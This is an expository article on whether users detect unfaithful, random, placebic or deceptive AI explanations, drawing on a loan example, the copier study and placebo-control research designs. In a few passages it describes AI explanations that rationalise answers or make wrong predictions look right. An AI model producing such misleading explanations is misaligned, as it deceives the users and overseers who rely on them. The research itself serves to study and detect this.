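# Can Users Tell When an AI System's Explanation Is Unfaithful, Random or Empty?

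## What makes an explanation faithful, random, placebic or deceptive?

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to their users. A modern system reaches an answer through far more numerical steps than anyone could follow, so researchers have built methods that attach a short explanation to the answer, such as a few highlighted words or a sentence that begins with "because". A loan officer or a fact-checker reads the explanation beside the system's recommendation and decides whether to follow the recommendation.

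An AI system's explanation can misstate what produced the answer, be random, or contain no information while still looking like a reason. Researchers have deliberately shown people explanations with these faults to find out who notices and what happens to the decisions of those who don't. The terms in this research sound alike and many papers use them loosely, so it helps to define them with one invented example.

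A bank uses a model to screen loan applications. The model computes a risk score between 0 and 1 from four entries on the form (income, existing debts, years in the current job and postcode), and the bank rejects anyone who scores above 0.50. One applicant has ordinary finances but scores 0.72 because her postcode raises her score. With a more typical postcode and everything else on the form unchanged, she would have scored 0.38 and got the loan, so her postcode caused the rejection.

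### Three forms of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input, such as a pixel, word or point in time, a score for how much it contributed to the output. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count attributions among the most common explanations of AI models in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. The simplest way to get the scores is to change one entry at a time and run the model again. Replacing the applicant's postcode with a typical one lowers her risk score by 0.34, so postcode gets +0.34. Replacing her debt with a typical amount lowers it by only 0.02. Her income is slightly better than average and gets −0.03, and her years in the job make no difference. Sun (2026) describes other methods in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Some measure how steeply the output responds to tiny changes in each input, and others fit a simple model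 that imitates the complicated one for inputs close to a single case. For text, the display usually highlights the words with the highest scores. For an image, it is a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. A red patch over a bird's beak marks those pixels as contributing most to the label "finch".

A written reason is a sentence or two of ordinary language, such as "We rejected your application because of your postcode." Sun sorts the systems that write such reasons by whether the answer or the explanation comes first. Some predict an answer and then generate an explanation from the input and the answer, some generate the explanation first and derive the answer from it, and some produce the two together. The order matters because an explanation written after the decision only has to fit the answer, whether or not it matches what the model computed.

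The last form is reasoning text, also called chain of thought, which a language model writes step by step before its answer. Given the loan application, the model might write that the income covers the repayments, that the debts are modest, that many borrowers in this postcode default, and that the bank should therefore decline. Developers adopted reasoning text mainly because it improved the answers, as Sun recounts, and its use as an explanation came with that. The text may rationalise an answer that the model would have given anyway, but a reader can easily take it for a record of how the model reached the answer, because it comes first and the model generates the answer with that text as input.

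### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about language-processing models, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, so it may vary from one reader to the next.

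Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since an explanation approximates the computation and by definition loses information. "Because of your postcode" leaves out the 0.02 that came from the applicant's debts, but it is still faithful enough for nearly anything she might want to do with it. Many researchers call the same property "fidelity", and Baer and colleagues prefer "correctness". More confusion comes from a second meaning of "faithfulness" in work on language models, where it can describe output that sticks to what the user supplied. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that many researchers mix the two up. A summary that adds nothing to its source document is faithful in this second sense, regardless of how the model produced it.

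An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people. It would learn that people usually justify loan rejections by pointing to debt, and might well write that our applicant owes too much. That explanation is fluent and sensible, but it misstates why the model rejected the application. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Suppose the model had picked up a quirk in its training data and penalised postcodes that end in 7. "We rejected your application because your postcode ends in 7" would then be accurate, but most people would take it for a software fault. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) mention earlier work whose high-fidelity explanations made no sense to human readers.

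Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also hold that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". If so, users could never spot an unfaithful explanation, but the claim is probably too strong. A loan officer who has watched three hundred applications go through may have noticed that applicants from certain streets keep being rejected. She would then know something about the model without understanding it, and to detect unfaithfulness she only has to tell faithful from unfaithful explanations better than chance. Some unfaithful explanations also look odd enough to raise suspicion, but the reader is then reacting to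 implausibility, which is a clue to unfaithfulness only where the two go together.

### Four letters about one rejection

The bank owes the applicant a letter. The faithful version is "We rejected your application because of your postcode."

Someone with access to the model can check that claim by changing the input. Sun describes the two usual tests. For comprehensiveness, the tester removes what the explanation points to and checks whether the output changes. Replacing the applicant's postcode with a neutral one lowers the score from 0.72 to 0.38, which turns the rejection into an approval. For sufficiency, the tester keeps only what the explanation points to and checks whether the output stays the same. With the applicant's postcode and typical values for the other three entries, the score is 0.73, still a rejection. The same tests on "your debts" give 0.70 and 0.41, so that explanation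 fails both. The tests work well on a model with four inputs, but Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that they are much less reliable on language models, because removing a comma can change the output, and a model may still give the same answer from stored knowledge after the relevant words are removed. The applicant can't run either test because she doesn't have the model.

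The placebic letter reads "We rejected your application because it did not meet our criteria for approval." It is phrased as a reason but tells her nothing new. The idea comes from social psychology, and Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied it to AI in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) write in *Beyond Satisfaction* that placebic explanations often restate known facts or tautologies without revealing the model's reasoning. The letter isn't false, but it is hard to place on any scale of faithfulness because it makes no specific claim about the model that could turn out wrong. American lending law prohibits letters almost exactly like this. A lender that refuses credit may not cite merely its "internal standards or policies", according to the rule quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*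 One purpose of the requirement, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, is to tell rejected applicants where their credit status falls short, for example that they have lived in the area for too short a time.

For the random letter, the bank's software picks one of the four entries at random and fills in the blank: "We rejected your application because of the number of years in your current job." The equivalent for a text is to highlight randomly chosen words, as Papenmeier and colleagues did. Unlike a placebic letter, a random letter makes a definite claim, which will be right one time in four. When it is right, the letter is identical to the faithful one, so no reader could tell from that letter alone that the reason was picked at random. Detecting this would take several letters and some idea of what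 the model does.

The deceptive letter reads "We rejected your application because your existing debts are too high." The bank knows that the postcode decided the matter, suspects that postcode stands in for ethnicity, and chooses a reason that applicants tend to accept. The letter is deceptive because the bank intends to mislead. The text generator trained on human explanations could have written the same sentence without anyone intending to mislead, and the applicant could not tell the difference. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "bogus explanations" for explanations with some plausibility and zero faithfulness, which covers both cases. The American rule similarly covers both. Its appendix, in the copy that CustomsMobile publishes, bars a lender from ticking the closest reason on a standard form if that reason was not a factor the lender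 used.

A deceptive explanation can also mislead people about the answer rather than the model. Suppose the rejection was a mistake, but the software persuasively justifies it to the loan officer with true but one-sided facts about the applicant. Herrewijnen and colleagues report the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make wrong predictions look right.

### A true reason and a right answer

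Whether an explanation is faithful to the model doesn't depend on whether the model's answer is right. In the loan example, the rejection is right if the applicant would have defaulted and wrong if she would have repaid. Either letter could accompany a right or a wrong rejection.

| | Rejection right (she would have defaulted) | Rejection wrong (she would have repaid) |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful:** "your postcode" | The letter gives the real reason for a correct decision | The letter gives the real reason for a mistake |
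| **Unfaithful:** "your debts" | The letter gives a false reason for a correct decision | The letter gives a false reason for a mistake |

Suppose a loan officer is good at catching wrong answers. She checks the applicant's bank statements, works out whether the applicant can afford the repayments, and overrules every mistaken rejection in the right-hand column, whichever letter came with it. In the left-hand column, her check confirms the rejection, so nothing prompts her to doubt the sentence about debts. She may even look at it less closely than usual. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) notes that agreement with an AI's judgment can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning.

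An auditor with access to the model has the opposite problem. He can swap postcodes and rerun the model to show that "your debts" is false in both columns, but he can't learn from this whether the applicant would have repaid. A faithful letter passes his test even when the rejection is wrong, so the mistake goes uncorrected. Plausibility doesn't help either of them much, because *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines a plausible explanation as one that seems logical, whether or not it is correct or reflects the model's reasoning.

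An explanation may also contain an error about the case itself. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that correct predictions can come with incorrect explanations and the other way round, but an incorrect explanation need not be unfaithful. Suppose another applicant's letter cites debts of 40,000 when she owes 4,000. She can see at once that the figure is wrong. But if a clerk mistyped it and the model used the mistyped number, the letter is still faithful, because it accurately reports what drove the score.

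How much these distinctions matter to a user depends on what she wants the explanation for. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the system's recommendation. Even an unfaithful explanation can do that. If a letter cites the applicant's debts, the loan officer can check the bank statements and may find out whether the rejection was right. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a more extreme case, in which a system highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because the nicer-looking highlights accompany the right answers, even though none of the highlights reflect how the model decided. Herrewijnen and colleagues nevertheless insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They are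 surely right about the applicant. If she believes the letter about her debts, she will spend a year paying them off, apply again from the same address, and be rejected again.

### Trust, reliance and detection

Trust and reliance are also easy to confuse. For Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, trust is an attitude. A person who trusts a system expects it to help her reach her goals when she is vulnerable and can't be sure of the outcome. Reliance is behaviour. The loan officer relies on the model when she acts on its recommendation. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An officer may distrust the model but follow it because she has many files to clear, or trust it but not have time to use it.

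People can rely on advice too much or too little. Raees and Papangelis call it over-reliance when people accept incorrect advice and under-reliance when they reject correct advice. They adopt a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Some researchers apply this definition more strictly, looking at cases where the person and the system first disagree and checking whether the person then accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. They do this because if the officer had already decided to reject an applicant before the model recommended rejection, her agreement shows little about how she uses advice.

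Both versions score the officer's decisions against the right answer and leave out her beliefs about the model. She could accept every correct rejection, overrule every wrong one, and still think that the bank turns people down over their debts. Warranted trust, a concept Spillner and colleagues take from earlier work, is more closely tied to the explanation itself. Trust is warranted only if it depends on what the system is like, so trust that stays the same when the system's behaviour or explanations change is unwarranted.

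Users can show that they have detected a bad explanation through a direct judgment, their ratings or their behaviour. The officer may be asked which letter gives the model's real reason. She may rate random letters lower for trust or satisfaction without being told to look for faults. Or she may follow the model's recommendation less often when it comes with a random letter. These signs need not agree. An officer who correctly identifies the letter about debts as false may still reject the applicant, as the model recommended, because she has read the bank statements and thinks the recommendation is right.

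## Do people accept empty reasons from one another?

The idea of a placebic explanation comes from an experiment at a library photocopier. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) doubted that people listen to each other as closely as most theories in social psychology assumed. They tested this by having strangers ask for a favour and give a reason that contained no information.

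### The copying machine

An experimenter watched the copier in the library of the City University of New York's Graduate Center. When someone put papers on the machine, the experimenter walked over just before the person paid and asked to go first. The researchers randomly assigned each of 120 adults to hear one of three wordings. Some heard only "Excuse me, I have 5 pages. May I use the xerox machine?" For others, the experimenter added a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". For the rest, the experimenter added "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use a copier.

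The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages. Langer and colleagues counted the favour as small if the other person had more pages than the experimenter, and large if that person had fewer. The table gives the share of people who let the experimenter go first.

| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small favour** | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| **Large favour** | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

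The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour but made no difference for a large one. The real reason seemed to help with the large favour, but the gap between 42% and 24% fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Langer and colleagues explain the pattern with a "script", a routine learned from many similar encounters. The script for favours is roughly "if someone asks for a favour and gives a reason, agree". The listener hears "because", expects a reason, and agrees without checking what follows. They call this behaviour mindless, meaning that people ignore the details that matter to the decision while appearing to act thoughtfully. They expected people to start paying attention when a message departs from its usual form or when agreeing takes effort. Waiting for a stranger to copy 20 pages takes some effort, so people listen to the reason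 and notice that it is empty.

They used office memos to test whether an unusual form changes how people respond. Most of the memos they found in 20 secretaries' wastepaper baskets were polite, unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries a memo that asked only for its own return to Room 238, which did not exist. Nine of the ten secretaries who got it as a polite, unsigned request sent it back, compared with 18 of the 30 who got a signed or more demanding version.

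The researchers recorded only what people did, so the copier result has another possible reading. Someone may notice that "because I have to make copies" is a silly thing to say and step aside anyway, since five pages don't take long. Liberman (2009) suggests in Language Log's *Generalization and truth* that people may have agreed out of pity, bemusement or reluctance to argue with an idiot. He also points out that the request without a reason was shorter than the other two, so length could explain part of the difference. In the terms of the loan example, the experiment measured reliance, and the researchers inferred from it that people had failed to detect the empty reason. Langer and colleagues partly concede this, writing that their subjects may have been thinking about something other than what the researchers considered relevant.

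### How well the copier result has held up

For small favours, the famous difference between 60% and 93% compliance amounts to five people. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that this difference of 33 percentage points has a standard error of 14, meaning that chance alone would typically move it by about 14 points. The difference is therefore just over two standard errors from zero. When small and large favours are combined, the empty reason raised compliance from 37.5% to 50%, a difference of 12.5 points with a standard error of 11. The evidence is weaker still for the claim that empty reasons work for small favours but not for large ones, because it depends on the difference between the two effects, which is 33 points with a standard error of 19. Favour size also wasn't fully random, because it depended on how many pages the other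 person had brought.

When the favour was large, 76% of people given the empty reason refused, but many retellings leave out the large favours. Liberman's example is a 2003 article by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that people accepted almost any request phrased as an explanation.

Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, tested different reasons at copying machines. In her first study, 82 people complied less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick". Both have the form of a reason, so a listener following the script should have treated them alike. In two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, reasons of the "don't want to wait" kind also got less compliance than the original requests, and neither study reproduced the 1978 result. Folkes concluded that people do process what they hear. Her studies are good evidence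 against the idea that any reason will do, but "I don't want to wait" isn't empty. It shows that the speaker is being selfish, and people may notice selfishness more readily than a missing reason. Langer and her co-authors replied, as Gelman quotes them, that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", which is a much weaker claim than the one most people remember.

Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, collected the later replications and converted the results to a common scale, *d*, which divides the difference between two groups by the spread within them. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. They put the original effect of giving a reason at 0.87 for small favours and 0.13 for large ones, and the pooled effect in Folkes's studies at about zero. They found only one published direct replication,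 by Key and colleagues in 2009. It succeeded, with an effect of 0.67 for the empty reason and 0.69 for the real one, each compared with giving no reason, although Key's team excluded 34 of 163 participants. Looser replications gave smaller effects. A 1998 study gave 0.22 or 0.43 for small requests, depending on whether an extra group is included. A 1995 study gave 0.15 for requests that people saw as small and 0.21 for those they saw as large, the opposite of what Langer and colleagues would predict.

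Heino and colleagues also ran their own test with Finnish vocational students who had agreed to wear a motion sensor for a week. They sent 273 of the students a daily text message reminding them to put it on. Half of them got reminders that opened with a vague reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". Those students wore the sensor for 4,550 minutes on average, against 4,480 for the others, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than about 0.3. This is a weak test of the copier result, because the students had already agreed to the request and many may not have read the messages closely.

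An empty reason probably gets people to agree to some small requests, because the only direct replication found a sizeable effect. The true size of the effect is unknown, and there is little evidence that it disappears when the request is large.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

People at the copier had a second or two to answer and were thinking about their copying. In a study by Weisberg and colleagues (2008), by contrast, people's only task was to judge explanations. They were told about psychological findings and asked to rate an explanation of each from −3 to +3, according to *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024).

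One of the 18 findings was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation is that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one is that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know than when they judge what they know themselves, which is circular because it only restates the finding. Half the explanations, good and bad, also attributed the effect to frontal lobe circuitry seen in brain scans, a detail that doesn't explain why knowing a fact distorts people's estimates.

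Weisberg and colleagues ran the experiment with 81 laypeople, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated the good explanations above the bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to the laypeople and also to the students, despite their course in the subject. It did not make the bad explanations more satisfying to the experts, and it made the good ones less satisfying to them.

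Because the bad explanations were circular, these experiments also show how well adults notice circularity when nothing distracts them. They rated the circular explanations lower than the good ones, but not by much. In the original study, the good explanations averaged 0.88 and the bad ones −0.28. When Väth and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 430 people, the averages were 0.89 and 0.20, a gap of about 0.7 on a seven-point scale. Even some experienced academics gave a circular explanation a 2 or a 3.

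People are better at telling good explanations from bad ones when they can see both. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015), 255 people compared good and bad explanations. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, they usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. Users of AI systems can rarely make this comparison, because the system normally gives only one explanation.

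Väth and colleagues confirmed the main effect of expertise: the less people knew, the more the neuroscience raised their ratings. Two other results differed from those of 2008. Neuroscience raised ratings of good and bad explanations by similar amounts, and the researchers found no clear sign that experts were better than others at telling good explanations from circular ones. An earlier study that they cite, by Hopkins and colleagues (2019), found a wide gap among experts, who rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66. The choice of material may explain some of the disagreement, because ratings in the online study varied about as much between psychological findings as between good and bad explanations.

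The same team had used the "curse of knowledge" example in a lecture on good scientific practice since 2008. On a scale from −2 to +2, 887 biology and biochemistry students gave the good explanation an average of 0.83 on its own and 0.28 with neuroscience added. They rated the bad one about zero either way. Adding neuroscience did not raise the ratings of either explanation, perhaps because the lecture was about sound science. But the averages varied considerably from year to year, and the pattern settled only after about 400 students had taken part. This is a reason to be cautious about results from the 22 students in the original experiment and the 15 or so people in each small-favour group at the copier.

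### What makes the extra detail persuasive

Adding neuroscience makes an explanation longer, and people tend to like longer explanations. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites the copier experiment as an example of this preference, alongside work showing that people like an explanation better when it adds an empty label for the thing it explains. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins separated the effects of length and neuroscience in a study with 322 people and found that each raised satisfaction. Nobody seems to have separated the effects of length and an empty reason as carefully for requests at a copying machine.

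Irrelevant detail from sciences other than neuroscience may also make explanations more appealing. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins and colleagues pointed out that earlier studies had only added neuroscience to psychology. When they tried other sciences, according to Väth and colleagues, people again preferred explanations with irrelevant detail about smaller parts or more basic processes, such as a line of chemistry in a biological explanation. People who knew more science were better at telling good explanations from bad ones.

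A picture of a brain does very little to make the text beside it more credible. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, set out to build on a well-known finding that it does. When that failed, they repeated the original study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. Farah and Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, report that the effect they found was minuscule.

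Bennett and McLaughlin have since combined 60 experiments on irrelevant neuroscience, with 13,800 participants. Väth and colleagues describe the effect on laypeople as mild but highly significant. It was stronger when people rated their own satisfaction or understanding than when they gave jury verdicts or judged how convincing an argument was. Irrelevant detail can apparently please people more than it changes their decisions.

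### Predictions for machine explanations

If people treat software as they treat each other, an empty reason should increase compliance most when following a system's advice takes little effort or risk, as with a film recommendation, and least when a loan officer would have to risk a large sum. Researchers who applied the copier design to software therefore had good reason to vary the stakes, but this prediction has the weakest support, for the reasons Gelman gives.

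Attention should matter too, but it is hard to study in a laboratory. Langer and colleagues warned that people there become self-conscious and think more than they normally would. A participant whose only job is to rate an explanation will probably read it more carefully than a loan officer with forty files to clear, so experiments may overstate how often real users notice that a reason is empty. But even careful readers may not notice, since many of the people who rated circular explanations had no other task and still found them satisfying.

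Expertise should help people recognize technical padding, but it may have to be expertise in the subject the padding is drawn from. The people who resisted irrelevant neuroscience were neuroscientists. A loan officer knows lending, so she should recognize that "it did not meet our criteria for approval" is empty. She may be less sure about a sentence that attributes the rejection to "nonlinear interactions in the model's deeper layers", which sounds like a more basic level of explanation but is just as uninformative.

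These predictions apply only to empty and padded explanations, whose faults an attentive reader can find in the text. Close reading would not reveal that the bank's letter about debts was false.

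## What does a placebo or random control show, and how is one built?

If Langer and colleagues had not included an empty reason as a third condition, they could easily have concluded that more people agreed to small favours at the copier because of the real reason's content.

Most experiments on AI explanations have no placebo or random control. One group sees the system's recommendation alone, another sees it with an explanation, and the researchers attribute any difference to what the explanation contained. But the second group also had extra text to read, phrased as a reason, and that alone could explain the difference. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) criticises this comparison, arguing that almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will satisfy users more than none.

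Suppose loan officers rate their trust in the bank's model from 1 to 7. The average is 4.0 with no explanation, 4.8 with the placebo explanation "it did not meet our criteria for approval" and 5.0 with the real reason. Without the placebo group, the full one-point increase would seem to come from the explanation's content. The placebo group shows that 0.8 of that point comes from having any explanation and only 0.2 from its content. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, point out that medicine likewise counts a treatment as effective only if it does better than a sham treatment.

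The group with no explanation is still needed. If the empty sentence irritated the officers and their trust fell to 3.5, trust with the real reason would be 1.5 points higher than with the empty sentence, but only 1.0 higher than with no explanation. Extra text can also do harm by taking up attention. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations drew users' eyes away from the shift plan they were deciding about, but did not significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they felt. The researchers liken this to the effect of placebic explanations. To test that idea, they would need a group that read uninformative text.

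Few studies include a placebo or random control group. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies and mentioned only about five that used placebo or random explanations. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) cites nine studies with a no-explanation baseline and three with a random or uninformative one. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) reported that most studies used a no-explanation baseline, and it relayed a proposal to use placebo explanations instead. In 2025, Shymanski and colleagues still found very few studies that had replaced the no-explanation baseline with placebo explanations.

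### Four ways to build the control

A control should match the real explanation in everything except its content. Researchers try to achieve this in four main ways, but each falls short in some way.

The simplest control is empty text, such as the sentence about the bank's criteria. It can't mislead the officer about the applicant, but it is usually shorter and vaguer than a real explanation, and she may get suspicious when the same sentence appears on every file. If she trusts the real explanation more, she may be responding to its length or detail. Padding the empty text would match the length, but padding can itself be persuasive, as irrelevant neuroscience was.

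An explanation built from randomly chosen features resembles the real one more closely, because it keeps the same layout and level of detail. As with the bank's random letter, some of these explanations will be right by luck, so researchers need to check their fidelity before calling it low. In a text, many random highlights land on words like "the" and "of". People may then object that the highlights look odd without knowing what the model did.

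A third option is to use a real explanation from another case. Style, length and vocabulary match exactly, and across the whole experiment each reason appears as often as it does in the real explanations. The details may reveal the swap, for example if the letter cites debts of 40,000 and the form shows 4,000. Other parts stay true, such as a sentence about how often the model errs, which applies to every applicant. The main reason may also still be correct. If postcode decides half of all rejections, about half the people rejected for their postcode will still receive a letter that names it. Experimenters should swap explanations only between applicants with the same outcome, or some rejected applicants will get reasons for an approval.

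The last option is to explain an untrained model. Researchers keep the explanation method and the case but replace the model's learned weights with random ones, then show the resulting heat map beside the trained model's answer. The map comes from the same software as a real one and has the same texture, and it can still contain a lot of information about the picture. Some attribution methods multiply each input by a measure of the model's sensitivity to it. A black pixel, stored as zero, then scores zero whatever the model has learned. A white bird on a black background will therefore stand out even when the weights are random, and a viewer who likes the map is responding to the photograph.

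### A worked design, with language models as the subjects

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used explanations from other cases as a control. No people took part. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the explanations and then served as judges, standing in for readers with little technical background.

The model being explained predicted a French household's weekly electricity use from the previous seven weeks' use, the time of year and the number of public holidays. For each of 60 weeks, a judge saw the prediction, the inputs, the feature attributions and the model's typical error. The judge then guessed whether the prediction was off by less than 5%, 5–15%, 15–30% or more than 30%, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

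In the first condition, the judge saw nothing else. In the second, it also got a written explanation of that week's forecast, in up to six bullet points. In the third, it got an explanation written for a different week. The team assigned these with a derangement, a random shuffle that leaves no item in its original place.

| | No text | Real text | Text from another week |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judgments** | 120 | 240 | 240 |
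| **Accuracy** | 0.450 | 0.479 | 0.458 |
| **Confidence, both judges** | 3.81 | 3.95 | 3.90 |
| **Confidence, DeepSeek-R1** | 3.62 | 3.90 | 3.71 |
| **Confidence, GPT-4o** | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.09 |

Chance could easily have produced these differences in accuracy. In another experiment, the team gave the judges the same material, and they scored 0.417 without the text and 0.392 with it. These scores were low partly because unusable answers counted as wrong. None of the scores in either experiment is good. The error was between 5% and 15% in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a judge that always chose that range would have scored 0.483.

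Both kinds of text tended to raise confidence. The increase was statistically significant for the real text (p = 0.002) and just missed the usual threshold for the swapped text (p = 0.051). The difference between the two texts was not significant (p = 0.12), so these results do not show that the real text worked better than the swapped text. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence.

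The averages suggest this, since the swapped text produced 0.09 of the 0.14-point rise, but they describe neither judge well. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose by 0.28 with the real text and by only 0.09 with the swapped text, which suggests that the content affected it. GPT-4o's confidence didn't change with the real text and rose slightly with the swapped text.

The swapped text also contained information. The explanation for one week in November 2009 listed a forecast of 175.44 kilowatt-hours, with 24.0 added for the time of year. Those figures are visibly wrong beside another week's data. The explanation also included the model's average past error, 20.55 kilowatt-hours, which is true for every week and is probably the most useful fact for guessing the size of an error. The judges already had that figure in all three conditions, which limits the problem. In an experiment where they didn't,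 the "placebo" would have given them useful information.

Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one shuffle and that their results are not direct evidence about people. They think the gap between how good an explanation sounds and how much it helps may be larger for human readers, but they have not tested this.

### Measuring detection

An experimenter can test whether people detect unfaithful explanations by showing them a mix of faithful and unfaithful ones and asking them to flag the unfaithful ones. A person's hit rate is the share of unfaithful explanations they flag. The experimenter also needs their false-alarm rate, the share of faithful explanations they flag by mistake, because someone who flags everything has a perfect hit rate even if they can't tell the two kinds apart.

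Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the area below it. Half the area lies below the centre, so z(0.50) is 0. z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.40) is about −0.25. A d′ of 0 means that the person can't tell the two kinds of explanation apart.

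| Loan officer | Unfaithful flagged | Faithful flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 60% | 40% | 0.51 |
| **B** | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| **C** | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| **D** | 20% | 5% | 0.80 |

Officer C flags nearly every unfaithful letter but cannot tell them from faithful ones. Officer D misses four in five unfaithful letters but discriminates better than officer A, because she hardly ever flags a faithful one. Her misses come from a reluctance to complain, not from an inability to see the fault, and a warning might be enough to fix that.

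The distinction changes how to read another experiment by Lukassen and colleagues. They fed the electricity model implausible data, such as very low use in the preceding weeks of winter, and asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. The explanations were faithful, because they accurately described what the model had done with the bad data, but they made a bad forecast look sensible. Judges flagged 30% of the unreliable forecasts when they saw no explanation and 15% when they saw one. The researchers conclude that the explanations made the judges worse at detecting failure.

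But the judges also raised fewer false alarms. They wrongly flagged 5% of the normal forecasts when they saw no explanation and about 1.7% when they saw one. These pooled rates give a d′ of about 1.1 in both conditions, which suggests that the judges could tell good forecasts from bad about equally well and that the text mainly made them readier to call any forecast reliable. The estimate is rough because there were only ten false alarms in total. For someone who acts on the forecasts, missed failures do the same damage whether the judges became worse at spotting them or just readier to trust. The experiment also had no swapped text, so it can't show whether the content reassured the judges or whether any fluent text would have done so.

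### How many people it takes

A study's power is its chance of finding an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the smallest difference that a study can detect with this power is roughly

*d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*)

where *n* is the number of people in each group and *d* is the same standardised difference as in the copier replications (unrelated to d′). The last two columns below assume that trust ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

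| People per group | Smallest detectable *d* | In points of trust, from 1 to 7 | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1.3 | 1.6 | ±1.1 |
| 63 | 0.5 | 0.6 | ±0.4 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 0.24 | ±0.17 |

A study with ten people per group will usually miss all but very large effects. This matters for the early evidence because the first study of placebic explanations from software was small. Rong and colleagues report that studies that assign each person to one condition usually have at least about 30 participants in total, and one had 12 per condition.

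A study with a placebo group needs more participants, because the effect of an explanation's content is normally only part of its whole effect. In the loan officer example, the real reason raised trust by 1.0 point over no explanation, and about 24 officers per group would be enough to detect that. It raised trust by only 0.2 points over the empty sentence, and detecting that would take about 570 officers per group. A team that recruits 24 per group will probably find no significant difference between the real explanation and the placebo, and may conclude that content doesn't matter.

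A non-significant result does not show that two explanations work equally well. Suppose ten officers read the real reason, ten read the empty one, and their average trust is identical. The margin of error is 1.1 points, so the real reason could raise or lower trust by a full point relative to the empty one. To show equivalence, researchers have to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, and then show that all plausible values of the difference lie within that limit. If the limit is 0.25 points, a study with identical averages would meet it with 400 officers per group but not with 63.

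Lukassen and colleagues tested whether the real and swapped texts were equivalent in their effect on accuracy. They counted the texts as equivalent if the odds of a correct answer with one were between 0.84 and 1.20 times the odds with the other. They required 95% of the probability to fall in that range, but only 43.1% did. Their data are compatible with the real text multiplying the odds of a correct answer by anything from 0.71 to 1.94, so it may have reduced accuracy, made no difference or helped quite a lot.

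### Testing what people learned about the model

Simulatability tests directly measure whether an explanation taught people how the model works, while trust ratings and decisions give only indirect evidence. In forward simulation, as Rong and colleagues describe it, people see an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they work out how to change an input to get a particular output. In a related task, they are given the change and predict how it will affect the output.

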